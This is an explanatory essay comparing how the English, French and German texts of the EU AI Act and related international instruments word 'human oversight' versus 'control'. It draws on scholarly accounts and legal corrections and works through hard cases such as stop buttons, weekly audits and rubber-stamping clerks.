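# How different legal words for control shape international AI oversight obligations

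## Which texts require human oversight of AI, and in which languages they bind

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal requirement that people watch an AI system while it is in use and be able to step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act contains this requirement and a Council of Europe treaty a related one, while diplomats in Geneva have argued for years over a military version. These texts exist in several languages, which have no common word for the idea.

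Article 14 of the AI Act is the clearest case. Its heading differs in the English, French and German versions, all of which are law. The English heading is "Human oversight", as shown on the *Article 14* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The French version, the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), has "Contrôle humain", literally "human control", although *contrôle* can also mean just a check or an inspection. The German version from the European Union (2024) has "Menschliche Aufsicht", literally "human supervision".

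Supervising and controlling are different jobs in ordinary speech. An exam invigilator supervises the candidates but has no say in what they write, while a pilot controls the aircraft. The French wording of Article 14 therefore raises the question of whether a hospital in Lyon has to do more than one in Dublin or Vienna. The English Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, where the French has "un contrôle effectif" ("an effective control"). Two years later the EU amended the Act, and a recital of the amending law mentions providers who keep "effective control" over their systems. The French text of that recital, in the European Union's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026), also has "un contrôle effectif", so the French uses the same phrase for what the English calls oversight in one text and control in the other.

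### Three bodies of text

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states directly, without needing national legislation. It exists in the EU's 24 official languages. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which fall into categories the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and must meet its strictest requirements short of a ban. The provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, who uses the system professionally, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 2, as it appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers outside the EU who sell into it.

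The body of Article 14 is more concrete than any of its three headings suggests. Overseers must be able to understand the system well enough to monitor it, stay alert to their own tendency to trust its output too readily (automation bias), interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The English, French and German texts all contain this list.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 in most cases. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August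 2028 to the systems in Annex I, which concerns AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The recitals (the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law) attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The amending law did not change the wording of Article 14.

Many systems will remain outside the Act even after those dates. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before its date only once the system's design changes significantly, and according to the recitals of the European Union's amending law, this exemption covers all further units of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must instead comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must now add matching requirements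 to the separate EU regulation on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028, and these will also need a word for oversight in each of 24 languages.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. The convention has two authentic versions, English and French. It can bind states and the EU if they ratify it, and it reaches companies only through the laws and other measures that those parties adopt, including measures on oversight. The United Kingdom, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By the end of 2025 it did not have enough ratifications.

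The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Since 2014 its parties have also discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The parties work in the UN's six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), and the treaty is authentic in all six. They usually say "control", often in the phrase "meaningful human control", meaning the human role that must remain in the use of force. The talks had produced no binding rule by the time of the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol would take effect only six months after twenty states had consented to it, so no state can be bound by one yet. The general law of armed conflict does apply to autonomous weapons, as it does to all weapons.

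Of the languages considered here, only English and French are authentic in all three settings. German is authentic only in the AI Act. A German ministry applying the Council of Europe convention may work from a German translation, but any use of *Aufsicht* there has no legal force of its own.

### Why the AI Act leaves out the military

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* traces the clause to the last stage of negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Recital 24, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, gives the reasons for the exclusion. National security remains the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU's founding treaty, and defence policy is subject to public international law, which the recital describes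 as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

The EU has left military AI to forums such as the weapons talks, where the vocabulary is different. A border agency using image-recognition software can have a duty of "oversight", while an army's use of the same software can fall under a debate about "control".

The line between the two regimes depends on use. Under Recital 24, quoted in the European Student Think Tank's *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (2025), a military system falls within the Act if it is later used, "temporarily or permanently", for other purposes such as humanitarian work or policing. If the system is also high-risk, Article 14 applies to it. It is doubtful that this will work cleanly. Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which is outside the Act, is difficult to tell from public security, which is inside it. Police forces and intelligence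 services often work on the same cases.

### What equal authenticity means

Equal authenticity is the rule that each official language version of a law or treaty has the same legal force. Officials may well draft an EU regulation in English first. The cover page of the French text of the EU's Digital Omnibus, for example, carries the note "(OR. en)", for "original English". But once Parliament and Council adopt the law, the English version has no priority, so a lawyer in Paris who relies on the word "contrôle" is relying on the law itself rather than a translation of it.

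If all 24 language versions are the same law, a company cannot rely on one version alone or choose the one with the lightest requirements. Where versions diverge, courts have methods for finding one meaning. A company that sells across borders will have to deal with the other languages anyway. Under Article 21 of the European Union (2024) text, which the Council published before final adoption, an authority can require a provider to show that its system complies, in an official EU language chosen by the member state. A provider that designed its system to meet the English requirement for "oversight" may therefore have to demonstrate in German that it provides *Aufsicht*.

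### Who does the overseeing

Two activities go by the name of oversight, and they involve different people. Operator-level oversight is the oversight of one system by the people who use it. A recruiter who looks at a ranking of applicants, sees that it makes no sense and sets it aside is doing this. Institutional oversight is the supervision of companies and public bodies by an authority, a court or a parliament. An inspector who arrives at the recruiter's firm and asks for the system's records is doing that. (The AI Act has its own use of "operator", as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. In "operator-level" the word has its everyday sense.)

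The Act contains both kinds of oversight. Article 14 covers the recruiter's kind, and the clearest example of the inspector's kind is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act. The European Union's Omnibus makes the Office responsible for, among other things, AI systems inside very large online platforms. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, seal offices and order a company to give them access to its AI systems. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, reviews the Office's fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. A firm can do well on one kind of oversight and badly on the other, for example if its staff are attentive and well trained but it refuses to let an inspector in.

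The English text of the Act usually separates the two, with "human oversight" for the recruiter and "supervisory" or "surveillance" authorities for the inspector. The French and German texts separate them less. Recital 10 of the French text calls the data protection regulators "autorités de contrôle" (literally "control authorities"), and Article 26(10) of the German text has "Aufsichtsbehörden" ("supervision authorities"). Both terms reuse the noun from the heading of Article 14. Within the Act, the adjective "human" usually prevents confusion, but a diplomatic statement may omit it, and a government that promises "le contrôle de l'IA" could mean either activity.

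### When a difference in wording matters

Almost every article of a 144-page law will differ slightly in meaning between any two language versions, but most of these differences have no practical effect. A difference in wording matters legally only if some conduct complies with one version and breaches another, and someone with authority would say so.

A missing word in the German version of the EU AI Act changed which systems one of its definitions covered. Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system, which sorts people into groups by features such as their faces. The definition is meant to exclude systems that are only a minor, technically necessary part of another commercial service. The German version lacked the word "nicht" ("not"), so it covered only those systems. Stand-alone software that sorts faces would have met the English definition but not the German one. In September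 2025, lawyers for the Council of the European Union circulated a correction, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), that adds the missing word. They used a procedure for "obvious errors in a number of language versions".

A subtler error in the same document concerned a single noun. Article 111(2), which spares older systems, covers "operators" in English. The German version used *Betreiber*, which dictionaries translate as "operator" but the German Act uses to mean "deployer". Read literally, the German provision left out providers, so a manufacturer still selling an unchanged older system could have claimed the grace period in English but not in German. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025), the official German correction of October 2025, replaced the word with *Akteure* ("actors").

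The language versions of Article 14 differ in a way that could affect the outcome of a case. Under paragraph 5 of the English version, a deployer of remote biometric identification may not act "on the basis of" a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The French wording is equivalent, but the German uses "allein aufgrund", "solely on the basis of". Suppose a casino's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned gamblers, one guard checks the visitor's identity card, and the casino turns the visitor away. Under the German wording, the casino can argue that it did not rely solely on the match. That argument is much weaker under the English wording, and the casino needed a second person to confirm the match. No court has ruled on a breach, because the duty does not start until December 2027.

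Who has the authority to interpret the wording depends on the text. National authorities and the AI Office interpret the AI Act first, and the Court of Justice decides in the end. The weapons talks have no court, so the nearest equivalent to a ruling is the meaning that the states themselves accept.

The September 2025 corrections do not change Article 14 in French or German, so "oversight" remains *contrôle* and *Aufsicht*. The Council of the European Union corrected a stray plural in the French Article 10 but kept "Contrôle humain". This is weak evidence that its lawyers saw no mistake there, since a procedure for obvious errors would be unlikely to change a word that the drafters had chosen on purpose.

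## Oversight and control in English

Whether "Contrôle humain" is a fair counterpart of "Human oversight" depends partly on how far "oversight" already means control. Merriam-Webster's definitions of *oversight* include "watchful and responsible care" and "regulatory supervision", which roughly match operator-level and institutional oversight. They also include "an inadvertent omission or error", which is presumably not the sense the EU intends. Dictionary.com lists "control" as a synonym for *oversight* in the sense of supervision. In ordinary English, then, speakers can often use the two words interchangeably, and any sharper distinction has to come from the legal text or from scholars.

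### What Article 14 requires

In the European Commission's English text, Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for such systems. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

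Paragraph 4 is the most specific part. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things. For software that ranks job applicants, these might look as follows:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation. A recruiter should be able to notice that it has started to put everyone over fifty near the bottom.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias.
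- (c) Interpret the output correctly. The recruiter needs to know whether a score of 80 indicates a strong candidate or just a complete application form.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Points (a) to (c) cover what the recruiter knows, and (d) and (e) cover what the recruiter can do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the list along similar lines. They argue that effective overseers need causal power (the ability to change something that matters), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. They find causal power and self-control in (d) and (e), epistemic access in (a) and (c), and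 both epistemic access and self-control in (b). Little in the Article corresponds directly to intentions. They also argue that a "mere observer" cannot oversee a system effectively, because watching a risk materialise does nothing to reduce it.

Many people would call the powers in (d) and (e) control. Human control is the power to direct, limit or stop what a system does. The control included in Article 14's "oversight" is mostly a power to refuse. Point (e) lets a person stop the system, and point (d) lets them limit the effect of its output. Article 14 provides much less power to direct the system. It does not require that the recruiter be able to choose which qualities the software looks for or set the pass mark, although "intervene in the operation" might cover some of this.

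How much of that power an overseer needs depends on the system. The five capabilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which Sterz and colleagues take to mean that not every system needs all of them in full. A factory robot that works beside people might need a stop button or manual controls. For software that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

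Paragraph 5 adds the two-person check on matches from remote biometric identification. The check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. According to *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may come from different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and an automatic entry in the system's logs can be enough to prove their separate checks. Unlike someone with a stop button, who interrupts something that would otherwise carry on, these two people must both agree before anyone may act on a match.

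All of this concerns the system's design, but even a well-designed system can have an ineffective overseer. Article 26(2) guards against that by requiring deployers to assign suitable people. Authority is a very important part of that requirement. A recruiter may have an override button but lacks the authority to use it if a manager would punish any departure from the system's ranking. Article 26(3), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Under Article 26(5), however, a deployer must itself inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, even when used according to the instructions.

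The word "control" does appear in the English text of Article 26, but there it means power over data, not human supervision of the AI system. Deployers must ensure that input data is relevant and representative "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data", and they must keep the system's logs if these are under their control.

### Control before the event, oversight after it

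Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would class a stop button as control rather than oversight. They criticize laws and standards, including the AI Act, for relying on "human oversight" without making clear what it is, and they distinguish the two terms by timing and level. Control is operational, and people exercise it before or during use to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or give someone an incentive to avoid future ones.

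Manheim and Homewood list programmed limits, sandboxes (closed environments that a system cannot act outside), shutdown procedures and the "human in the loop" (a person whose input is part of the system's operation) as forms of control. Under oversight they list audits, incident reviews, liability rules and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail before release. Red-teaming resembles control in its timing, but it only finds problems, which someone else has to fix. Manheim and Homewood conclude that "preventative oversight ultimately requires control". For example, an alarm that detects odd behaviour prevents nothing unless someone who hears it can step in.

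They draw partly on research into company boards. For *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight*, Cullen and Brennan (2017) interviewed 21 directors of investment funds in Ireland and then held a six-hour focus group with some of them. These funds are unusual companies because they typically have no employees, and the financial firm that creates a fund (the promoter) selects both its directors and the businesses that do its work. None of the directors used "control" to describe their own role, and one disliked the term because "it suggests we have more power than we do".

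Cullen and Brennan distinguish the words by whether people can observe the work directly and whether they can act on it directly. People who can do both have control, which Cullen and Brennan define, borrowing from the economist Edward Herman, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". People who observe directly but take no action are monitoring. Oversight is the weakest role, since overseers observe only indirectly and "can only obtain consequences through another party". Manheim and Homewood present a softer version of this scheme, in which overseers may or may not intervene afterwards.

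By these tests, an Article 14 overseer is in control. The recruiter sees the ranking and can throw it out without asking another party. A fund director's position is closer to that of a regulator who has to work through reports and cannot operate the system directly, but the director has even less power, since AI Office officials can impose fines. The interviews are good evidence that professionals notice a difference between the English words "oversight" and "control", but weak evidence of what the EU meant in 2024, because they concern one kind of board, which Cullen and Brennan chose because its power is so limited.

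Manheim and Homewood's scheme is also less strict than their main definitions. They recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and either intervenes or fixes the failures that come to light. Someone watching a dashboard is therefore doing oversight until they intervene, and control from then on. This is coherent, but it means that the same person can move between the two categories several times a day.

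### The overseer as a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two human roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is "in the loop". If the system carries on by default and the person can block or change the result, the person is "on the loop". They illustrate this with an older scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of role the human has, although the scale presents it as one more small step towards automation.

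One definition of human oversight places it on the loop. It describes an overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared for and is in a position to consciously monitor operations" and to intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. On this definition, an overseer is therefore not a necessary link in each decision. However, being on the loop does not make someone an overseer. For example, a night guard who has an emergency switch but does not know what the machine does is on the loop, but is not prepared to oversee it.

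Timing matters less to Baum and Laux than to Manheim and Homewood. A person on the loop can watch the system live, review its decisions periodically, or set limits for it in advance and revise them with experience. Only the person watching live can change an individual decision before it takes effect, while the others change how the system will behave in future.

Baum and Laux apply their scheme to the AI Act, though they say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. They contrast Article 14 of the Act with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers widely read that phrase as requiring a person in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that an employee who approves everything without looking could satisfy this wording and still protect nobody. Article 14 requires that the system "can be effectively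 overseen", and in their view a well-prepared person on the loop may provide better protection than a formal approver.

### Which account fits Article 14

The two accounts conflict most plainly over a person who watches a running system and can shut it down. Baum and Laux see this as the classic position of an overseer. Manheim and Homewood class only the watching as oversight, and the shutdown as control. The accounts also disagree about limits that someone sets before the system runs. Manheim and Homewood call these control. Baum and Laux treat them as a way of being on the loop, and possibly as oversight, if the person can revise them later.

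Baum and Laux are closer to the text of Article 14. It places oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", and its list of what an overseer must be able to do ends with a stop button, in point (e). That point would not belong under oversight if oversight happened only afterwards or in a boardroom. Manheim and Homewood do help to explain why it is there. Paragraph 2 makes prevention one of the aims of oversight, and if preventive oversight requires control, Article 14 could not achieve its own purpose without points (d) and (e).

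Paragraph 5 fits Baum and Laux's account less well. Two people must confirm a biometric match before the deployer may act on it. Their check is therefore a required step in the decision, yet the paragraph treats it as one of the "oversight measures" from paragraph 3, and Recital 73 calls it an "enhanced human oversight requirement". Baum and Laux do not discuss this check. They could reply that each of the two people has two roles, one outside the matching software and one inside the decision to act on a match, since their account lets one person hold both. This reply is reasonable, but the Act does not make that distinction, and Article 14 does not require that the system be able to work without its overseer.

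The reply also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as does Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control. They describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate, but is a human in the loop, and so a means of control, if they are treated as one system. Baum and Laux likewise say that their categories depend on how one defines the decision process. A manager could therefore turn oversight into control by redefining the system, without changing how the production line works. Manheim and Homewood think the choice of boundary can still affect how a company manages the system, which is plausible, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the company has complied with the law.

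Neither account has legal authority, and no court has interpreted Article 14. Sterz and colleagues expect defining "effective" to be one of the main tasks for the courts, because paragraph 4 seems to them a loose collection of useful items, some very concrete and others vague.

### Three hard cases

#### A stop button that nobody has time to press

If a surgical robot can make a damaging cut in a tenth of a second, a surgeon with a stop button can't react in time to prevent it. Manheim and Homewood list shutdown procedures as control, but they also describe a "speed mismatch", where harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. In such cases, control has to come from limits that engineers set in advance, as in a car's fuel injection system. Baum and Laux similarly conclude that a driver is not meaningfully on the loop during automatic emergency braking, although someone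 who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand has some influence. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference.

The surgical robot has the stop button that Article 14(4)(e) mentions, but paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, and the button does nothing to prevent the first bad cut, even if it prevents a second. The provider would need to build in a further measure under paragraph 3(a). Recital 73 mentions "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", such as a limit on where the blade can go. This limit probably would not be enough on its own, because Article 14 requires oversight by people. The safest reading is that the robot needs both the limit and a surgeon who can deal with problems that develop more slowly. Checking whether this arrangement works is harder than checking for a button.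 *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a trade-off between simple checklists and costly experiments.

#### A weekly audit of past decisions

When a bank uses software to decide on small loans and a manager reviews the week's refusals every Friday, that review is, for Manheim and Homewood, oversight in its purest form. Its value depends on whether the bank can still put things right. They point out that banks sometimes catch fraud after the event but in time to reverse the transaction. The Friday review doesn't help a refused applicant who has lost a flat in the meantime, though it may help next week's applicants.

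Baum and Laux would put the manager on the loop, but with influence only over the software's future behaviour. If the bank held back its refusal letters until Friday, they would class the same review with live monitoring, because their test is whether someone can step in before a decision takes effect, even if that is days later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote, divides human oversight into three layers: real-time oversight, enforcement of legal and contractual obligations, and "systemic" oversight, which involves looking for patterns across many decisions in order to recalibrate or retrain the system. The Friday audit belongs in the systemic layer, so it would count as human oversight of a kind.

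Article 14 does not rule out a weekly audit either. The software is still in use when the audit takes place on Friday, and point (d) includes the power to "reverse" an output, which is only possible after the output exists. But point (d) also covers the power not to use the system "in any particular situation", and point (e) covers stopping it. If the software starts refusing everyone on Monday morning and nobody can intervene until Friday, the bank will struggle to argue that people oversee it effectively. A weekly audit could provide much of the oversight for refusals that are easy to reverse, but it is unlikely to be enough alone where a decision causes immediate and lasting harm.

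#### A clerk who must approve every output

An employer's software drafts rejections for job applicants, and a clerk has to click "approve" before each one goes out, so the clerk looks more powerful than in either of the other cases. Manheim and Homewood class the clerk as a human in the loop, which they treat as a form of control, but they warn that such a step can put "a veneer of human oversight" on a process that is really automated. Baum and Laux class the clerk as a gate, and rubber-stamping does not make the clerk an overseer in their view. The clerk could be both a gate and an overseer if the employer prepares them to oversee and they are able to do it.

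Automation bias is the obvious danger. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a machine is nearly always right. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The clerk also has duties besides oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must both guard against unfair selection and invite only the best candidates, duties that may conflict. Article 14(4)(b) requires only that the system enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and a clerk who is fully aware of it can still approve the system's output without checking it.

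Employers have better options than an on-screen warning. The clerk could form a view of each application before seeing the software's output, which makes it easier to judge whether that output is sound. According to Sterz and colleagues, forcing people to think about a case for some time before they decide also seems to help, although it makes them like the system less. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions. None of these measures will help much if the employer expects the clerk to clear four hundred rejections in a morning. That clerk would be an example of the illusion of human control that Gaube and colleagues warn about, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

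Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output. A clerk with the time, training and authority to refuse could well be an effective overseer under the Act, regardless of how Baum and Laux would classify the approval itself. But the employer might do better to drop the approval step, let the rejections go out the next day, and give the same clerk the morning to look for bad ones and the power to withdraw them.

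## Contrôle, Aufsicht and the other words in the EU AI Act

The term for human oversight in Article 26(2) of the AI Act is *contrôle humain* in the French version and *menschliche Aufsicht* in the German. Both terms appear again in Article 27(1)(e). Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers must describe their human oversight measures in the assessment.

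### What contrôle covers

The French noun *contrôle* has an older sense of checking and a newer sense of power, as in *perdre le contrôle de sa voiture* (to lose control of one's car). It comes from *contre-rôle*, a duplicate register that officials kept to check the original. The older sense remains in *contrôleur*, the word for a ticket inspector on a train.

The French version of the Act has both senses. In the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the French print of May 2024, *contrôle* corresponds to at least six English words: "oversight", "check", "monitoring", "supervision", "review" and "control". The German print of the same date, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), uses several words where the French uses *contrôle*.

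| Passage | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, heading | human oversight | contrôle humain | menschliche Aufsicht |
| Recital 33 | identity checks | contrôles d'identité | Identität feststellen (to establish identity) |
| Article 17(1)(b) | design control | contrôle de la conception | Entwurfskontrolle |
| Article 28(1), on bodies that certify AI systems | monitoring | contrôle | Überwachung |
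| Article 28(7) | supervision of fundamental rights | contrôle du respect des droits fondamentaux | Überwachung der Grundrechte |
| Article 26(10), on data protection regulators | supervisory authorities | autorités de contrôle | Aufsichtsbehörden |
| Article 26(10), on permission to use biometric identification | judicial review | contrôle juridictionnel | justizielle Überprüfung |
| Article 19(1), on a system's logs | under their control | sous leur contrôle | ihrer Kontrolle |
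| Recital 28 | social control | contrôle social | soziale Kontrolle |

*(The table shortens some phrases and puts some German words into their dictionary form.)*

In the French text, *contrôle* can mean a check or a form of power. In an identity check, a design control or a judicial review, someone compares a thing with a standard to find out whether it passes. Recital 33 also mentions "contrôles aux frontières" (border controls), which are partly checks of this kind. The word refers to power in Article 19, which requires providers to keep their systems' automatic logs as far as these are "sous leur contrôle", meaning roughly that the providers hold them or can get at them. The *contrôle social* that recital 28 condemns is power over how people behave.

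The verbs used with *contrôle* suggest that *contrôle humain* means checking rather than power. In French, as in English, people carry out (*effectuer*) checks and exercise (*exercer*) powers. Article 14(4) describes the overseers as people "chargées d'effectuer un contrôle humain" (tasked with carrying out a human *contrôle*), and Recital 33 uses the same verb for officials who carry out identity checks ("effectuer des contrôles d'identité"). Where the Act means power, it uses *exercer* instead, as in Article 26(4), where a deployer "exerce un contrôle sur les données d'entrée" (exercises control over the input data).

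A French reader of Article 14(4) is therefore likely to think first of an inspection, and "human control", the literal translation of the heading, is slightly misleading. This inference from usage is fairly modest, because the rest of paragraph 4 goes well beyond inspection. The French overseer, like the English one, can disregard the system's output and switch the system off.

### "Un contrôle effectif"

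The English and French versions of Article 14(1) also differ in grammar. The English text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses a verb ("effectively overseen"), while the French uses a noun ("un contrôle effectif").

*Effectif* differs slightly from "effective". In ordinary French it means real or actual, as opposed to nominal, and the usual word for something that works well is *efficace*. The French Act uses *efficace* elsewhere, as in Recital 26 ("ensemble proportionné et efficace de règles", a proportionate and effective set of rules) and Article 10(5)(a), which has "de manière efficace" where the English has "effectively". If an overseer at a bank examines every loan decision but catches hardly any of the mistakes, that *contrôle* is *effectif* in the sense that it takes place. It is much harder to call it *efficace* or *wirksam*, the German adverb in Article 14(1), which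 means that something has an effect.

The bank would be unwise to build a defence on this. EU law in French regularly uses *effectif* for "effective", as in *recours effectif*, the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A remedy that exists but never helps anyone would hardly satisfy that right. French Article 14(2) also gives *contrôle humain* the same purpose as the English text, to prevent or minimise risks, and an overseer who misses nearly everything does little to achieve it.

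French Article 14(4)(a) uses a separate verb for monitoring, *surveiller* (to watch over). Overseers must be able to "surveiller correctement son fonctionnement", or "duly monitor its operation" in the English version. Monitoring is only part of one of the five capabilities in paragraph 4, so *contrôle humain* has to be wider than *surveiller*. The German text makes the same distinction, with *beaufsichtigen* (to supervise) in paragraph 1 and *überwachen* (to monitor) in paragraph 4(a). All three versions use one word for the whole task and another for monitoring, which counts against reading either *Aufsicht* or "oversight" as mere watching.

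### Controlled and overseen in recital 27

Recital 27 is useful for comparing the language versions because it uses "controlled" and "overseen" side by side. It summarises seven non-binding ethical principles that an expert group drew up for the Commission in 2019. The first, "human agency and oversight", includes the idea that a system can be appropriately "controlled and overseen" by people. The French version has "contrôlé et supervisé", and the German has "kontrolliert und überwacht".

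In the French recital, "oversight" is *contrôle* in the name of the principle, but "overseen" is *supervisé* in the explanation because the translators needed *contrôlé* for "controlled". The German text similarly uses *Aufsicht* in the name and *überwacht* in the explanation.

A French lawyer could read this in two ways. *Supervision humaine* was evidently available, so perhaps the drafters of Article 14 rejected it because they wanted something stronger. Or perhaps they considered *contrôle* the normal French for "oversight" and used another word only when the sentence required it. The second explanation is more likely, because the recital uses *contrôle humain* as the name of the principle, and it would be odd for the name to mean more than its definition.

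The French also has no word for "appropriately", which the German keeps as *angemessen*. Read alone, the French sentence describes systems that people can control and supervise, without qualification. This is unlikely to matter, because the recital says that the principles are non-binding and French Article 14(4) includes the limit. It requires overseers to have the five capabilities "dans la mesure où cela est approprié et proportionné" (to the extent that this is appropriate and proportionate).

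The German version of Article 14(4) is less clear than the French. Overseers must be "angemessen und verhältnismäßig in der Lage", literally "appropriately and proportionately able", to do what the paragraph lists. This could describe how able they must be, while the French more plainly allows that some capabilities may not be needed in full.

### Maxwell on a "chaotic" vocabulary

Winston Maxwell, who directs law and digital studies at the engineering school Télécom Paris, complained about these terms when the Act was still a draft. According to the school's account of a seminar on AI and finance, Maxwell pointed out that the English version had "human oversight" and the French had "contrôle humain", which is "not exactly the same thing".

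In the slides for the talk, *Le contrôle humain des systèmes algorithmiques*, Maxwell (2023) describes the wording of European texts as "un vocabulaire chaotique" (a chaotic vocabulary) and lists thirteen competing expressions. They include *intervention humaine* (human intervention), *garantie humaine* (human guarantee), *examen humain* (human examination), *"véritable" contrôle humain* ("genuine" human *contrôle*) and *supervision humaine complète à tout moment* (complete human supervision at all times). Two of the thirteen are in English, "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop".

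"Human intervention" is the term used in the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22(3) applies when a computer has made an important decision about someone without human involvement, in the cases where the regulation permits this. That person can ask the organisation responsible for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Télécom Paris account has "significant human intervention", but Article 22 does not use the adjective "significant". Under this rule, a person intervenes because someone has complained, while an overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act is supposed to be there already. The two terms describe different duties, so it is reasonable for the law to have both.

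"Control" is also easy to mistranslate in data protection law. The company that decides how to use personal data is the "controller" in English, the *responsable du traitement* (the one responsible for the processing) in French, and the *Verantwortlicher* (the responsible one) in German. The French *autorité de contrôle* is the regulator that supervises this company, so a reader who matches the words by their appearance will confuse the two.

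Maxwell's other main example was a directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app, which was still a draft in March 2023. The slides quote its provision on contested decisions, which requires someone to help "clarifier les faits, les circonstances, et les raisons" (clarify the facts, circumstances and reasons). The English text of the adopted directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, calls this "human review" and makes "human oversight" a separate duty.

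Oversight under the Platform Work Directive is a different activity from oversight under the AI Act. Platforms must evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect workers. This is closer to a weekly audit of loan refusals than to a person with a stop button, though it happens far less often. The overseers must also have the authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing their job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection. Because the directive works through national laws, the word that a courier in France or Germany can rely on is largely the one that the national parliament chose.

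Two EU laws both say "human oversight", but one means being able to step in while a system runs and the other centres on a regular evaluation. This is a better example of chaos than the list of thirteen terms, because a lawyer who sees "intervention" and "oversight" will at least suspect that they differ, whereas the same term in both laws gives no warning.

Maxwell's classification of *contrôles* shows how much the French word can cover. "System" controls apply to a whole algorithm and include choosing its parameters and their weights, testing and auditing it, and interrupting it when something goes wrong. "Individual" controls apply to one decision, which a person verifies before it takes effect or reviews after a complaint.

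Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. They would class the choice of parameters and the interruption as control, and the audit as oversight. In French all three are *contrôle*, so explaining the distinction in French would take a second noun, such as *maîtrise*, for control.

Maxwell also lists conditions for *contrôle* to be *efficace* (effective), including the authority and practical ability to intervene in the system and change the decision. That condition would be redundant if *contrôle* already meant power.

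### Aufsicht, Überwachung and Kontrolle

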